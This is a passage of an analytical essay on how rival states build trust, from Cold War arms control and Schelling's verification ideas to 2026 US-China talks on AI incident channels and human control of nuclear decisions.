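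Trust between the leaders also seems to have mattered. Reagan and Gorbachev met five times, and by 1988 Reagan was saying that his "evil empire" remark belonged to another era. Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, did not automatically share this trust. His administration took office in January 1989 and spent several months reviewing its policy towards Moscow before committing itself.

These explanations are compatible, since economic trouble could have given Gorbachev a reason to seek relief and personal trust could have made it seem safe to try. But in all of them, both sides could still retaliate, so a mistake would have been survivable.

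### When empathy backfires

Each side might lower its suspicion faster by imagining how it looks to the other. Much of the suspicion described earlier arises because governments think nobody could reasonably fear them. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this remedy with parallel survey experiments on members of the public in China and the United States. In both countries, they found the kind of thinking that feeds a security dilemma.

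Asking people to take the other country's perspective helped less than scholars had expected, and it could backfire when people saw that country as a threat to their own identity or goals. This may be because people who try to see a dispute as their rival does can conclude that the rival really does want something they themselves are unwilling to give up. For example, an American who thinks hard about how Taiwan looks from Beijing might become more worried about a war.

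The respondents were not officials, who have more information and can test their impressions in negotiations. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that better understanding always makes people less afraid. Gorbachev's view of Western fears mattered because he changed his forces in response, and Western governments could check the change by counting tanks.

### Seeing that no attack is coming

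A government can also become less afraid without changing its opinion of its rival if it can see that the rival is not preparing to attack. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), Schelling argues that enemies have a common interest in making surprise attacks harder, and that this interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He notes that ancient rulers who hated each other exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass and even exchanged spies so that each would get reliable information about the other.

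His modern equivalents included American and Soviet observation posts on each other's soil, which would help with the false alarms in his warning-system model. In the earlier example of an ambiguous alert, a suspicious state's estimate of the chance of an attack rose from 5 to 19 percent, and it struck first. Suppose it also had observers at its rival's bases who would notice nine out of ten planned attacks and raise a false alarm one time in 20 when no attack was planned. If they reported nothing unusual, the estimate would fall to about 2.4 percent. A state that would strike only above 10 percent would wait, although it still thought just as badly of its rival's motives.

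The Stockholm agreement of 1986 required European states, the United States and Canada to announce large military exercises in advance. It also let a worried government demand an inspection that the other side had no right to refuse. These rules mattered because an exercise can hide preparations for an invasion.

Schelling also thought that rivals could limit arms without a treaty, with each side holding back only as long as the other did. He pointed out that the superpowers had already stopped testing nuclear weapons this way, and that their bombers seemed to keep to lines each side could recognize. A complete ban works better here than a partial one, because both sides can easily see whether someone has broken it. But informal restraint can easily end, as it did when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the year after the essay appeared.

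He warned that such measures can quickly become outdated. A satellite that helps both sides by warning of an attack might a year later look like "a vicious targeting aid". By the time negotiators had agreed on what to allow, new evidence might show that they were mistaken. This problem is serious with AI, because a country could easily hide an improvement in analysing satellite images. Observers might also see nothing before a cyberattack on a command network, whereas they can see missile crews getting ready.

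### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have discussed several of these measures but have agreed on very little that would expose either side to risk. Their last formal meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023. According to the Arms Control Association, China chose not to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons came a year after that meeting.

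Most of the recent activity has been about AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, before Xi Jinping's summit at the White House. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents that affect national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote as the summit ended that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced that the two sides would hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

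Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no verification or enforcement and do not restrain AI development. She treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

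A channel between the American and Chinese governments could be very useful if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network. A group of security experts from both countries warned that such an incident might leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals include putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over major cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*).

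A government that had ordered the intrusion would use the hotline to deny it, just as an innocent one would. The denial would be convincing only if the caller offered evidence, such as records of what the system had done, and the other side had time to check it. The other side also has to take the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

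At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement in an interview (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It might reduce the risk of a machine starting a war by mistake, but it does little about a safe first strike. A president could keep the promise and still personally order an attack on submarines that an AI system had found. Neither side can easily verify that the other is keeping it. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

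The two presidents' joint statement with Vladimir Putin that day gave no specific steps on nuclear weapons, but there were small signs of movement. Trump said that China had offered to stop its build-up if the United States cut 2,000 weapons. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control. China may have softened its position, but it could easily restore the demand.

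The proposal closest to Schelling's is for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported in October that the Trump administration was pushing for this. Visits could help each side see what the other was building, but they could also help it choose targets, which would worry China more because its arsenal is smaller.

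Private contacts have also continued, and in November a delegation of former senior US officials led by NTI, an American nonprofit, met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces might be easier to reach than broader AI agreements or traditional arms control. This is plausible because both governments fear losing control of their own weapons. But Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, thinks that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship. A measure against accidents would leave most of those gaps in place.

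### How long a thaw takes

The quickest agreements of the Cold War took days or weeks, but some followed years of diplomacy. The hotline agreement came ten days after Kennedy's speech of June 1963 and the test-ban treaty eight weeks after it, but diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958. In 1991 Gorbachev answered Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons in eight days, after six years of summits, treaties and inspections. Nearly four years passed between Reagan's speech of January 1984 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and seven and a half between the speech and START.

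Yoder and Haynes's results can be used to estimate roughly how many gestures a frightened state might need to see. About half of their players were security seekers, so a cooperative move at the lowest stakes should have raised the odds that a partner was peaceful by a factor of about 1.5. At the highest stakes, the factor was nearly 5.7. Suppose a state thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is planning to attack, and that only a greedy state would do so. In the earlier example, when a technology made the victim's losses very large, this suspicion had to fall below about one in 400. That would take two gestures at the highest stakes or eight at the lowest.

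The estimate is crude, because a government might dismiss a second gesture for the same reasons as the first. But Gorbachev's two most convincing gestures, the missile treaty and the troop cuts, came a year apart, and the first came almost three years after he took office. American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up an incident channel, a much smaller step than either of Gorbachev's, 22 months after their statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

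Rivals who waited until a fast takeoff, lasting weeks or months, to start building trust would almost certainly be too late. They would have more time if armed forces were slow to adopt the new systems, as Winter-Levy expects. Even then, the technology could change what each side had to fear during negotiations, and a gesture that was safe when talks began might no longer be safe by the end.

This makes it more important to start early, because the work is slow. Officials can agree in advance who will answer a hotline, what counts as an incident and what evidence each side would accept. These arrangements could save hours in a crisis, though they would not show that either government is peaceful. Concessions that do reveal motives are also safer to make now, while both countries can still retaliate if they have misjudged each other.
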